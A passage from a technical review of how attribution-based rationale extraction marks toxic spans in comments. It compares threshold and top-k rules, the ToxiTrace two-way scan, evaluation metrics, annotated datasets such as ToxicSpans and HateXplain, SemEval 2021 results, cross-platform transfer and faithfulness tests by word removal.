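### How many words to mark

A value threshold marks every word that scores above a fixed number. When Pluciński and Klimczak applied one to attention weights, 0.12 gave the best agreement with human marks. In the example, this threshold marks "moron" and "bigot". Because attention weights sum to 1, at most eight words can exceed 0.12, however many insults the comment contains. In a comment of eight words or fewer, at least one word must exceed it, even if the comment is harmless.

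Pluciński and Klimczak also tried a cumulative threshold, which marks words from the highest score down until they account for a chosen share of the total score. A share of 0.48 worked best. In the example, "moron" alone has 0.52, so the rule stops there and misses "bigot". If the scores were spread evenly, the same rule would mark about half the words. A cumulative threshold therefore suits comments whose insults score about equally, but does badly when one extreme insult outweighs several milder ones.

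SHAP scores do not sum to 1, so Pluciński and Klimczak rescaled them to do so, which worked better than using the raw scores. In the toy classifier, an insult has a Shapley value of 0.684 when it is the only one and 0.473 when it is one of two. After rescaling, these values become 1 and 0.5, both well above a threshold of 0.12.

However, rescaling erases how toxic the classifier found the comment. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so all three words pass the threshold although none had much effect. Negative scores cause a different problem if the software divides by the total. Scores of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.6 add up to 0.1, so they become 4, 3 and −6.

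Top-k selection marks the k highest-scoring words, however high or low their scores are. With k = 3, it marks "moron", "bigot" and "he's" in the example. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared values of k from 3 to 25 with thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5, and neither rule was better in every case. For integrated gradients on HateXplain, the overlap with human marks was 0.28 with a threshold and 0.21 with top-k. For LIME on posts that mix Hindi and English, it was 0.11 with a threshold and 0.27 with top-k.

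A fixed k marks as many words in a seven-word post as in a 200-word one, so some researchers let k vary. The simplest way is to mark a fixed share of the text. The top 15% of the example is one word, "moron". In *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021) kept the 75% of words with the most attention, dropped any with a weight below 0.0001, and then removed stop words such as "and". Nearly all the attention tended to fall on one word, so the minimum weight probably did most of the filtering. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), cited in *ToxiTrace*, proposed setting k from the peaks in the scores.

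### Joining pieces and filling gaps

BERT's tokenizer splits "moron" into "mo" and "ron", so a threshold applied to the pieces can highlight half a word. Khan and colleagues avoid this by marking the whole word if their system marks any piece of it. Their system learned from span-level labels, but the rule works equally well on attribution scores, where it amounts to giving each word the score of its highest-scoring piece. Salemi and colleagues average the pieces' scores instead, which makes a split word less likely to pass the threshold.

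The tokenizer also discards spaces, so two neighbouring marked words become two spans with an unmarked space between them. Pluciński and Klimczak found that spaces made up 9.54% of what the annotators had marked. Filling gaps barely improved the character F1 of a BERT model trained on span-level labels. The score rose from 0.6720 to 0.6735 with one-character gaps filled, and to 0.6730 with gaps of up to two characters filled.

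Wider gaps are harder to handle because they contain words. Schouten and colleagues tried merging spans up to 0, 1 or 9,999 characters apart. The last setting joins everything from the first marked word to the last, so the example becomes one highlight, "moron and a bigot". Whether this helps depends on whether the annotators also marked the words in between. Khan and colleagues found that HateXplain's annotators had marked pronouns, conjunctions and stop words between offensive words, and they removed these marks to make the data more like the shared task's. But the shared task's annotators also marked some function words, such as the "of" in "piece of crap", and Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many systems missed them. A rule based only on distance cannot distinguish an "of" inside one insult from an "and" between two.

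### The two-way scan of ToxiTrace

Scattered highlights are a bigger problem in Chinese, where classifiers usually read single characters, many of which have no clear meaning alone. ToxiTrace therefore looks for places where the scores rise and fall steeply, and marks what lies between them. Its scores $s_i$ are the lengths of gradient-times-input vectors. The scan has four steps:

1. Compute the mean score $\mu$ and the typical step $\tau$, which is the median absolute difference between neighbouring scores.
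2. Read from left to right, and start a span at any token that scores above the mean and is more than one typical step above the token before it: $s_i > \mu$ and $s_i - s_{i-1} > \tau$.
3. End the span at the token where a steep fall finishes: $s_i - s_{i+1} > \tau$ and $s_{i+1} - s_{i+2} \le \tau$. If there is no such token before the scores sink to the mean, end at the last token above the mean.
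4. Scan again from right to left, and merge the spans from both passes where they overlap.

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.143 and $\tau$ is 0.15. In the pass from the left, the score rises by 0.50 at "moron", falls by 0.47 and then levels off, so "moron" is a span. The score rises by 0.24 at "bigot", where the comment ends, so "bigot" is also a span. The pass from the right finds only "moron", because it starts at "bigot" and has no earlier score to compare it with. The pass from the left has the same problem with the first word of a comment, which is a good reason to scan in both directions.

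The scan does not fill gaps. If "piece" and "crap" score highly but "of" is below the mean, it returns two spans. It produces a continuous span only when the scores stay high throughout or fall gradually.

ToxiTrace tested the scan on 2,533 Chinese texts with span-level labels, using a RoBERTa classifier trained only on post-level labels. Marking the top 15% of tokens gave an overlap F1 of 52.3, while the scan gave 65.1 with the same classifier. Recall rose from 42.4 to 71.3, but precision fell from 68.4 to 59.9.

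This measure counts a span as correct if it overlaps a human-marked span by more than 50%, but it is unclear whether this means 50% of the human span or of the two spans combined. The first reading would not penalize spans that are too long. But character F1 also rose, from 43.0 to 55.2, with gains in both precision and recall, so longer highlights alone cannot explain the improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from keeping the marked text continuous, because the scan also lets the amount of marked text vary from post to post, which a well-chosen threshold would do too.

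### The span labels hidden in the threshold

Although the classifier trains without span-level labels, choosing a threshold usually requires some. Pluciński and Klimczak chose 0.12 and 0.48 by trying many values and comparing the resulting spans with human marks on validation data. Salemi and colleagues chose their percentage and minimum weight in the same way. In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues described their attention-based systems as requiring only post-level labels, but they tuned the threshold on the 10% of their 11,000 span-labelled posts that they had set aside for development.

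Choosing a threshold takes far fewer span-level labels than training a model on them, and a few hundred posts would probably be enough. But the best threshold does not carry over well to other settings. For integrated gradients, Schouten and colleagues found a best threshold of 0.081 on HateXplain and 0.133 on the shared task's data when a classifier first filtered out the posts it considered non-toxic. Without the filter, the best thresholds were 0.238 and 0.474, presumably because the threshold then also had to keep non-toxic posts free of marks. The best thresholds for LIME were different again. Anyone who moves to a new platform or attribution method will therefore probably need to retune the threshold on span-labelled posts from the platform in use.

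Tuning also affects what the rationale means. The classifier still ranks the words, but human annotations now determine how many are marked. This is fine for labelling spans but harder to justify for explaining a decision, since the classifier may have relied on more or fewer words than people would mark.

There are several options for someone with no span-level labels at all:

- They can use the ToxiTrace scan, which computes both of its cut-offs from the scores of the text itself.
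- They can fix k or a percentage in advance. This is a guess, though an informed one, since most toxic spans in the shared task's training data are single words.
- They can show the scores as a heat map and leave the cut-off to the reader.
- They can remove words in order of score until the classifier changes its decision, and mark the words removed. With a decision threshold of 0.8, the toy classifier stops flagging "You stupid idiot" after losing one insult, so this rule marks only one of the two.

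The last option seems best suited to explaining a decision, because its stopping point depends on the classifier, but it is a poor way to find every insult. With any of the options, some span-level labels are still needed to measure how well the marked spans agree with the ones people would mark.

### Measuring agreement with human marks

The shared task used character F1. Let $S$ be the set of character positions that the system marks in a post, and $G$ the set that a majority of annotators marked. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's marks that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the human marks that the system found, and F1 combines the two:

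$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the example, $G$ contains the ten characters of "moron" and "bigot". A system that marks only "moron" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A system that marks all of "moron and a bigot" covers 17 characters, ten of which are in $G$, so its precision is 0.59, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.74. (For the post as Khan and colleagues print it, the precision would be 0.67 and the F1 0.80.) Character F1 is therefore higher for a system that highlights some harmless words than for one that misses an insult, at least when the harmless words are short.

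The organisers computed F1 for each post and then averaged over posts. The average F1 can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall, because a post with high precision but low recall, or the reverse, gets a low F1.

Token F1 uses the same formulas but counts words or word pieces instead of characters. "Moron and a bigot" has four words, two of them correct, so its token F1 is 0.67, the same as for "moron" alone.

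Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares whole spans. *ERASER* defines the IOU of two spans as the number of tokens in both divided by the number of tokens in either. A marked span counts as a match if its IOU with any human-marked span is above 0.5, and precision, recall and F1 are calculated from these matches. "Moron" matches one of the two human spans exactly, for an F1 of 0.67. "Moron and a bigot" shares one of its four tokens with each human span, so its IOU with each is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.

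*HateXplain* (2020) applies this definition to hate speech. Qureshi and colleagues report the overlap without the 0.5 cut-off, so IOU figures from different papers are not always comparable.

The table gives the scores for each set of marks in the example.

| Marked words | Rule | Character F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moron" | Cumulative threshold of 0.48, or top 15% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
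| "moron", "bigot" | Value threshold of 0.12, or two-way scan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "he's", "moron", "bigot" | Top 3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "moron and a bigot" | Value threshold, then all gaps filled | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |

Every row starts from the same attribution scores, so the result on any of these three measures depends on the cut-off and the joining rule as well as the attribution method.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this by using the scores directly. Software lowers a threshold from the highest score to the lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. In the example, "moron" and "bigot" have the two highest scores, so the AUPRC is 1. If "he's" had scored between them, precision would have been 1 at "moron" and 2/3 at "bigot". The AUPRC, computed as the average of these two values, would have been 0.83.

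A good ranking of words can still produce bad spans. Muscato and colleagues report a HateXplain classifier with an AUPRC of 0.745 but an IOU F1 of only 0.141. A variant that learned from every word marked by any annotator had a lower AUPRC, 0.239, but a higher IOU F1, 0.495. AUPRC is the better measure for comparing attribution methods, but moderators see highlights, which also depend on the cut-off.

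### Posts without marks, and posts that may not be toxic

If annotators marked nothing in a post, $G$ is empty and recall is undefined. The shared task therefore gave a system an F1 of 1 for such a post if the system also marked nothing, and 0 if it marked even one character.

This rule has a large effect because such posts are common. They make up 19.7% of the shared task's test set, so a system that never marked anything would score 0.197, while random marking scores 0.122. In the full collection of 11,000 posts, where about 5,000 have no marks, the same system would score about 0.45. Top-k and cumulative rules always mark something, so they get 0 on all of these posts unless another component suppresses their output.

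The classifier itself can leave a post unmarked if it predicts that the post is non-toxic. The shared task did not need this step, because the organisers supplied only posts that people had already rated toxic. Moderators also see non-toxic posts, so a system for them has to predict toxicity first. If it wrongly classifies a toxic post as non-toxic, it misses every toxic span in that post.

Salemi and colleagues included this step, and their attention-based system had an F1 of 0.609 in the competition. When they replaced the classifier's predictions with the true labels, F1 rose to 0.808. All the posts were supposedly toxic, so the true label presumably indicated whether a post had any marked span. That information alone would guarantee a perfect score on every post without one.

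Schouten and colleagues tested both situations on data that included non-toxic posts. With a threshold tuned on toxic posts and no filter, integrated gradients left only 7% of HateXplain's non-toxic posts unmarked. When a classifier first filtered out the posts it judged non-toxic, and the threshold was retuned for both kinds of post, 81% of the non-toxic posts stayed unmarked, but F1 on the toxic posts fell from 0.540 to 0.467.

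## How closely the marked words match those that people mark

In the 2021 shared task, the best rationale extraction system reached a character F1 of 59.9, where 100 is perfect agreement with the annotators. The winning system, trained on span-level labels, reached 70.8, and a word list built from the same labels reached 65.0. Rationale extraction therefore finds much of what people mark, but a simple word list can do better when span-level labels are available.

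The value of these scores depends on the human marks used to compute them. Most comparisons in English use either HateXplain or a collection of news comments with two versions, the 2021 competition data and the 2022 dataset ToxicSpans.

### How people made the datasets

The news comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting start-up. When it closed in 2017, its founders worked with Jigsaw to release more than two million comments, and crowd workers rated them for toxicity. For the competition, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took comments that most of these workers had found toxic and hired new raters to highlight the word sequences responsible. They told the raters to tick a box and highlight nothing if the comment was not toxic or if all of it would need highlighting. A rater who left a comment unmarked may therefore have found it either harmless or toxic throughout.

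A character counts as toxic if a majority of the raters highlighted it. The organisers measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and always above 0.55 on larger ones.

For ToxicSpans, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave raters separate boxes for "not toxic" and "the whole post". Five raters marked the same 87 posts, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.48. On the 31 posts that all five considered toxic, it was 0.65. Raters who agree that a post is toxic thus agree fairly well on which parts are toxic, and much of the disagreement is about whether the post is toxic at all.

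The HateXplain researchers searched Twitter and Gab for posts containing words from lists of hateful and offensive terms. They tested 621 crowd workers in a pilot and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label, though these were not always the workers who had chosen that label. According to *HateXplain*, workers highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 tokens.

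Because the search used word lists, posts with only indirect abuse are probably rarer in HateXplain than on the platforms. The three content words that workers highlighted most often in offensive posts, "retarded", "bitch" and "white", occur in 47% of those posts.

| | Competition data (2021) | ToxicSpans (2022) | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,629, all toxic | 11,006, all toxic | 20,148, of which 11,415 hateful or offensive |
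| Source | Civil Comments | Civil Comments | Twitter and Gab |
| People marking each post | 2 to 7 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Agreement on the marks | kappa 0.55 to 0.61 | kappa 0.48 to 0.65 | alpha 0.49 |
| Toxic posts with no marks | 6% in training, 20% in testing | about 45% | about 3% |

The alpha for HateXplain comes from Muscato and colleagues. Alpha and kappa correct for chance slightly differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

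### Why the share of unmarked posts differs

Schouten and colleagues found no marks on 6.1% of the competition's training posts and 19.7% of its test posts. About 45% of the posts in ToxicSpans have no marks. The 2022 paper also gives this share as 48.7%, but that may be a mistake, because 48.7% is exactly the share of posts *with* a toxic span in another dataset it uses. The competition data and ToxicSpans draw on the same set of about 30,000 toxic comments and overlap at least partly, but neither paper explains why their shares of unmarked posts differ.

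The agreement study suggests that 45% is about the share one would expect if every rater's vote counts. At least half of the original raters had considered each of the 87 posts toxic, but most of the five new raters considered only 51 of them toxic. The other 36 posts, or 41%, cannot contain a character that most of the new raters highlighted, since most of them saw nothing toxic there. Some other posts will be unmarked because raters highlighted different words or ticked the box for the whole post.

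The 6.1% in the competition's training data is harder to explain. The organisers planned for seven raters per post, but some posts have only two on record. The record may leave out some raters who highlighted nothing, though this is a guess. Suppose two raters highlight "crap" and three tick the box for a harmless post. If all five count, "crap" has two votes out of five and stays unmarked, but if only the first two count, it has two out of two. Missing raters would also fit with the training spans being much longer than the test spans (13.1 characters on average, against 7.9), since a majority would be easier to reach without them. The organisers also suspected that their way of combining annotations had contributed to the number of unmarked posts.

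So most unmarked posts in ToxicSpans are probably ones whose toxicity is disputed, and only some contain sarcasm or veiled insults. The released data include each rater's marks and ticked boxes, so readers can separate the two kinds.

### Results of the 2021 competition

The table lists the main systems that Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared on the 2,000 test posts.

| System | Labels used for training | Character F1 |
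|---|---|---|
| Winner, three BERT-based models that vote | Span-level | 70.8 |
| Word list built from marked words | Span-level | 65.0 |
| BERT with SHAP | Post-level | 59.9 |
| Linear support vector machine with LIME | Post-level | 59.2 |
| Logistic regression with LIME | Post-level | 58.9 |
| Best word list from outside sources only | None from the competition | 51.0 |
| LSTM with attention (two teams) | Post-level | 49.7 and 50.1 |
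| Word list built from toxic and non-toxic posts | Post-level | 41.6 |
| LSTM with word removal | Post-level | 38.3 |
| No marks at all | None | 19.7 |
| Random marks | None | 12.2 |

Comparing results within a single team shows the value of span-level labels most clearly. Pluciński and Klimczak scored 59.9 by applying SHAP to a BERT classifier and 65.1 by training BERT on the words that people had marked. Their combination of five span-trained models reached 68.6. Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021), in *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, had a wider gap, with 59.2 for LIME on a linear classifier and 67.8 for SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that learns to predict whole stretches of text. But they changed the network as well as the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

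Surprisingly, a linear classifier did almost as well as BERT. Like the toy classifier, it gives each word a fixed weight, and LIME's scores largely follow those weights. The system is therefore close to a word list learned from post-level labels. The competition's other list of this kind, which was built only by comparing how often words occur in toxic and non-toxic posts, scored 41.6. The classifier has the advantage of fitting all the weights together, so a harmless word that often appears next to "idiot" need not get a high weight.

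The two LSTM methods did worse. Word removal probably suffered when a post contained two insults. One test post begins "what a dummy, dummy", and deleting either "dummy" leaves the other in place. LIME and SHAP did better than attention, and the organisers concluded that this was true of methods that work with any classifier. But word removal also works with any classifier, and it came last. The LIME and SHAP systems also used different classifiers from the attention systems, so the ranking does not show the effect of the attribution method alone.

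The winning team built the word list that scored 65.0 by keeping words that were frequent inside the marked spans but not outside them. The list had higher precision than the team's winning system but lower recall. When the team added related words from a thesaurus or from word embeddings, recall rose but F1 fell to about 64. A list like this does well because most spans are single common insults, and the annotated spans show which ones annotators mark. Lists that drew only on outside sources scored between 33.1 and 51.0. A public list called Orthrus reached 61.1, but the organisers do not class it with these. BERT with SHAP scored almost nine points higher than the best of the outside-source lists. That is the fairer comparison for someone without span-level labels, although the SHAP system did use some to set its threshold.

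### What a score means when 45% of posts have no marks

In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained two classifiers on ToxicSpans posts and an equal number of non-toxic comments, without the span-level labels, and used attention to mark words. One of these, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), reached a character F1 of 57.7. A BiLSTM trained on the span-level labels reached 58.9, and SpanBERT, the best span-trained system, reached 63.0. Adding 80,000 posts with post-level labels raised the attention-based BiLSTM's score to 58.8.

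The gap between attention and span-level training is larger than it looks, because a system that marks nothing would score about 45 on this dataset. It would get full credit for every post that people left unmarked. One of the researchers' baselines, which marked every word that had occurred in a training span, scored lower, at 41.0, presumably because it marked something in almost every post.

The score is an average over two kinds of post:

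$$F_1 \approx 0.45\,u + 0.55\,m$$

$u$ is the share of unmarked posts that the system also leaves unmarked, and $m$ is its average F1 on the posts that do have marks. If the BiLSTM left every unmarked post unmarked, its score of 57.7 would imply an $m$ of 23. If it left half of them unmarked, $m$ would be 64. The same score could therefore come from a system that is nearly useless for finding toxic words or from one that is quite good at it.

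In one test set of 1,001 posts, SpanBERT marked nothing in 217 posts where annotators had marked something, and marked something in 173 posts where they had marked nothing. It marked too few of the toxic spans or too much text in only 28 posts. So 93% of its errors were about whether to mark anything at all. Gaps of a point or two between systems on ToxicSpans are therefore very weak evidence of which system chooses the right words, and some may be due to chance, since the standard errors are as large as a point.

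BERT's attention scored only 49.1, although BERT was a better classifier than the BiLSTM. Its AUC, the probability that a random toxic post gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, was 96.1%, against 90.9% for the BiLSTM. A better classifier does not necessarily match human marks better, because accuracy on whole posts depends on the final output and not on where the attention goes.

The same two kinds of network compare differently on HateXplain. *HateXplain* marks the five highest-scoring tokens in each post, about as many as people marked, so the system needs no rule for when to leave a post unmarked. With classifiers trained only on post-level labels, BERT's attention had a token F1 of 49.7, and the attention of a bidirectional recurrent network had 36.9. AUPRC, which needs no cut-off, was also higher for BERT, at 77.8 against 64.3. IOU F1 was low for both, at 13.0 for BERT and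 16.7 for the recurrent network, as expected when five separate tokens have to match whole phrases. BERT's attention can evidently rank words well. Its low score on ToxicSpans may be due more to the threshold, which also had to leave almost half of the posts unmarked, than to the ranking. The researchers in the 2022 comparison also gave the two classifiers different training objectives, so the network was not the only difference between them.

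### Moving to another platform

A platform that adopts rationale extraction will often use a classifier trained on someone else's data. Schouten and colleagues tested how well this works by training on either the competition data or HateXplain and marking words in the other dataset. They applied four attribution methods to BERT classifiers: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT, which traces changes in the network's activations relative to a baseline input. For comparison, they trained BERT on span-level labels, built word lists from the marked words, and tried four ready-made lists of abusive words. The table gives character F1 on toxic posts when the system is given the post-level label "toxic".

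| Method | HateXplain, same training data | HateXplain, trained on the competition data | Competition data, same training data | Competition data, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Plain gradients | 44.1 | 39.0 | 53.6 | 33.2 |
| LIME | 40.6 | 23.5 | 45.9 | 17.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 27.3 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 17.5 |
| BERT trained on span-level labels | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
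| Word list built from marked words | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Best ready-made word list | 47.4 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

On familiar data, integrated gradients beat the best ready-made list by 7 to 12 points. On unfamiliar data, the ready-made list scored highest. It was never fitted to either dataset, so its score does not change. The lists built from marked words kept 34% of their F1 on average, span-trained BERT kept 50%, and the rationale systems kept 62%. On the competition data, both gradient methods overtook span-trained BERT.

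The advantage of ready-made lists is less certain than it looks in the table, because a different list scored best in each dataset. The four lists ranged from 36.4 to 47.4 on HateXplain and from 34.9 to 46.1 on the competition data. Without span-level labels to test the lists on, somebody could have picked the worst of the four, which was no better than the best gradient method in either dataset.

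F1 also falls because the two groups of annotators were marking different things, not only because people write differently on news sites, Twitter and Gab. HateXplain's annotators were justifying a label of hateful or offensive, while the competition's raters were looking for whatever made a comment rude enough to drive people away. The two sets of marks have little in common. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues marked every word in ToxicSpans that HateXplain's annotators had ever highlighted, F1 was 10.6, against 7.3 for random marks. A system that has learned to mark what one group marks will do badly on the other's data, even if it handles the language well.

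When Schouten and colleagues used a HateXplain classifier to decide which of the competition comments were toxic, the score of the best ready-made list fell to 23.4 and that of integrated gradients to 22.4. Marking no words at all would have scored 19.7. The classifier had labeled so many toxic comments as harmless that the choice of method for marking words made little difference.

### Results in Urdu and Chinese

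Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) made a similar comparison for Urdu in *MUTEX*. They collected 14,342 texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube, 54% of them toxic, and had annotators label each word. Agreement between annotators was much higher than in the English datasets, with a kappa of 0.82. One reason may be that the Urdu texts contain more direct insults and profanity, as the researchers point out.

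A multilingual network trained on these word labels reached a token F1 of 60.0. Two systems that used only labels for whole texts came fairly close. One scored 53.8, using a first network to select words and a second to classify the text from those words alone. The other identifies toxic words from the attention weights and scored 52.7. These gaps of six and seven points are similar to the five-point gap that Pluciński and Klimczak found in English, but the absolute scores are not comparable because the English ones are calculated over characters and the Urdu ones over tokens. The paper also needs some caution because it gives the average text length as 7 to 9 tokens in one place and 102 in another.

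*ToxiTrace* reports a character F1 of 55.2 for its two-way scan in Chinese. This is slightly below the BiLSTM's 57.7 on ToxicSpans, but it is probably the better result because every Chinese test text has marked spans. A system that marked nothing would score 0 on the Chinese texts, compared with 45 on ToxicSpans.

None of these newer results changes the 2021 ranking, in which systems trained on span-level labels performed best on data similar to their training data. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that a SpanBERT model trained on span labels marked toxic spans better than the large language models it was compared with.

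### What the systems get wrong

Rationale systems mostly fail by marking too little. Schouten and colleagues examined 450 errors from their tests on unfamiliar data. About 37% of the rationale systems' errors involved missing an explicitly toxic word. For the ready-made lists, the share was 20% on HateXplain and 2% on the competition data. False alarms appeared in 22% to 26% of the rationale systems' errors, compared with 48% to 61% of span-trained BERT's. The lists also raised false alarms, such as marking "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame", which better whole-word matching would prevent.

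Some words were probably missed because the threshold for marking them was too high for the new data. When integrated gradients marked the competition comments with a HateXplain classifier, 1,209 of its 1,710 faulty predictions contained no marked words. If the only problem had been poor ranking, it would have marked the wrong words instead of none.

Another cause is the problem of two insults, where one strong insult accounts for most of the score. A classifier can have enough evidence to reach a decision without using every toxic span that the annotators had to find. In one ToxicSpans post, annotators marked both "weak blood" and "Loser". A system that marks only "Loser" has perfect precision but finds 5 of the 15 marked characters, for an F1 of 50. Pluciński and Klimczak point out that this might be good enough as an explanation for a user, since the few most toxic words may be clearer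 than a complete list.

Phrases cause a smaller loss. People mark "piece of crap" as a unit of 13 characters, but a classifier is unlikely to give "of" a high score. Marking "piece" and "crap" separately gives an F1 of 82, and marking only "crap" gives 47. Filling the gap between marked words would help in the first case but not in the second. Systems trained on span-level labels have trouble with phrases too. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that long spans, which are rare and depend on context, were especially hard to find. In Urdu, Arshad and colleagues attribute 34% of their span-trained system's errors to wrong boundaries, such as marking "stupid" but not the rest of "extremely stupid person".

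Some of the errors counted against systems are annotators' mistakes. Schouten and colleagues considered the human marks doubtful in 41% of the HateXplain errors and 24% of the competition errors they examined. They chose these cases because a system's output differed from the marks, so the share of doubtful marks in the whole datasets must be lower. Eilertsen and colleagues found similar problems with HateXplain's post-level labels. Their classifier's output differed from the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed these posts judged 335 of the labels to be problematic. In ToxicSpans, one post with no marked words suggests "a tax on stupid ideas like yours". SpanBERT marked a toxic span in it and scored 0, though many readers would also call the span toxic.

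Other posts are toxic without containing a toxic word. One ToxicSpans example complains about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", though each word is harmless on its own. Sarcasm can also be toxic without a toxic word, as in "Great job ruining everything". Arshad and colleagues attributed 28% of their system's errors to sarcasm and other toxicity that depends on context, and another 12% to indirect insults. More span-level labels might not help, because people also disagree about which words to highlight in these posts.

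A classifier can still recognise many of these posts as toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used SpanBERT to search 2,778 toxic posts from another dataset for toxic spans, then scored the posts with a BERT toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.94 for posts where SpanBERT had found a span and 0.80 for the rest. SpanBERT no doubt missed insults in some of the rest. But where a post contains no toxic word, the classifier must be using something else, perhaps the mention of a group or a combination of ordinary words. An attribution method would still give those words scores, and a system that marked the highest-scoring ones would get an F1 of 0 on the post, even if the classifier had used exactly those words.

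## Testing faithfulness by removing words

If a classifier relied on the words in a rationale, removing them should lower its confidence in the decision, and keeping only those words should preserve that confidence. Neither check needs human annotations, so both work even when the classifier used words that no annotator would highlight. *ERASER* turned the first check into a measure called comprehensiveness and the second into one called rationale sufficiency, and later work on hate speech commonly uses both.

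### The two measures

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the comment $x$. If $r$ is the rationale and $x \setminus r$ is the comment without it, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, because a fully sufficient rationale scores 0.

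The toy classifier gives "You stupid idiot" a probability of 0.993. Four possible rationales get these scores:

| Marked words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.946 |
| "idiot" | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| "stupid", "idiot" | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0 |
| The whole comment | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0 |

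"Idiot" gets 0.262 on both measures because the two insults are interchangeable, and one of them remains whether "idiot" is removed or is the only word kept. Marking both insults gives the best possible scores, but so does marking the whole comment, which explains nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same number of marked words.

In the other version of the toy classifier, where a second insult adds nothing, sufficiency distinguishes between two rationales that comprehensiveness scores the same. Marking only "idiot" and marking only "You" both give a comprehensiveness of 0, but sufficiency is 0 for "idiot" and 0.684 for "You".

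### Negative values

Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident about the rationale alone than about the whole comment. Suppose the toy classifier also gives "thanks" a weight of −2. "Thanks, you stupid idiot" then has a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953. The rationale leaves out "thanks", which counts against the decision, so the two insults alone still have a probability of 0.993 and a sufficiency of about −0.04.

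Eilertsen and colleagues explain negative values similarly, saying that the context interferes less with the classifier's prediction when the input is only the rationale. Another possibility is that a string of insults without a surrounding sentence is so unlike the training data that the output becomes extreme.

Lower sufficiency scores count as better, so a rationale ranks higher if its probability exceeds that of the full text than if it matches it exactly. This ranking is questionable if the aim is to explain the original output. Negative comprehensiveness is a clearer warning sign, because it means that removing the rationale made the classifier more confident in its original prediction.

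### Choosing a length and adding a control

Attribution methods score every word, so the researcher has to decide how many words to remove. *ERASER* offers two options. Software can mark as many words as people marked on average in the dataset, or it can mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. With $r_k$ as the rationale at step $k$ and $B$ as the set of five shares, average comprehensiveness is

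$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

At step 0 the software presumably removes nothing. Average sufficiency has the same form. *ERASER* calls these averages the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

The shares suit long documents better than comments. An average HateXplain post has 23 tokens, so the shares come to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12 tokens if the software rounds up. The last step removes about twice as many tokens as people marked, so the insult will probably be among them even if the ranking is poor.

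A score also needs a baseline, because removing any words can change the output. *ERASER* therefore gives tokens random scores, ranks them, and averages the results over ten runs. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, gradients 0.142, attention 0.129 and random scoring 0.058, so all three methods did better than chance. On a fact-checking dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random scoring 0.034, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122, so attention's scores there are hardly evidence of faithfulness.

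None of the seven datasets in *ERASER* concerns toxicity, but its results show that the most plausible rationales are not always the most faithful. Attention agreed best with human marks on five datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (the drop in predicted probability when the rationale is removed) on six. On film reviews, attention's AUPRC against the human marks was 0.417 and LIME's was 0.280, but removing the words LIME chose lowered the probability more.

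A sufficiency of 0, which normally indicates a faithful explanation, means little unless comprehensiveness is well above 0. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial texts from which BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, could not learn the task well. Plain gradients strongly favoured certain words and positions, yet their sufficiency was 0.00. Other methods also scored 0.00, and comprehensiveness was 0.00 too, because the output did not depend much on which words were present.

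### Results on hate speech

Eilertsen and colleagues include baselines from the HateXplain researchers, who applied attention and LIME to the same classifiers. The table shows the two classifiers trained with attention but without human rationales.

| Classifier | Method | Token F1 against human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
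| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.369 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |

LIME has lower sufficiency on both classifiers. It also has higher comprehensiveness on the recurrent network, while attention has higher comprehensiveness on BERT, but only by 0.011, which is too small a difference to mean much. The table has no random control. These results give less reason to distrust attention than *ERASER* does, perhaps because a few slurs dominate many HateXplain posts and every reasonable method finds them.

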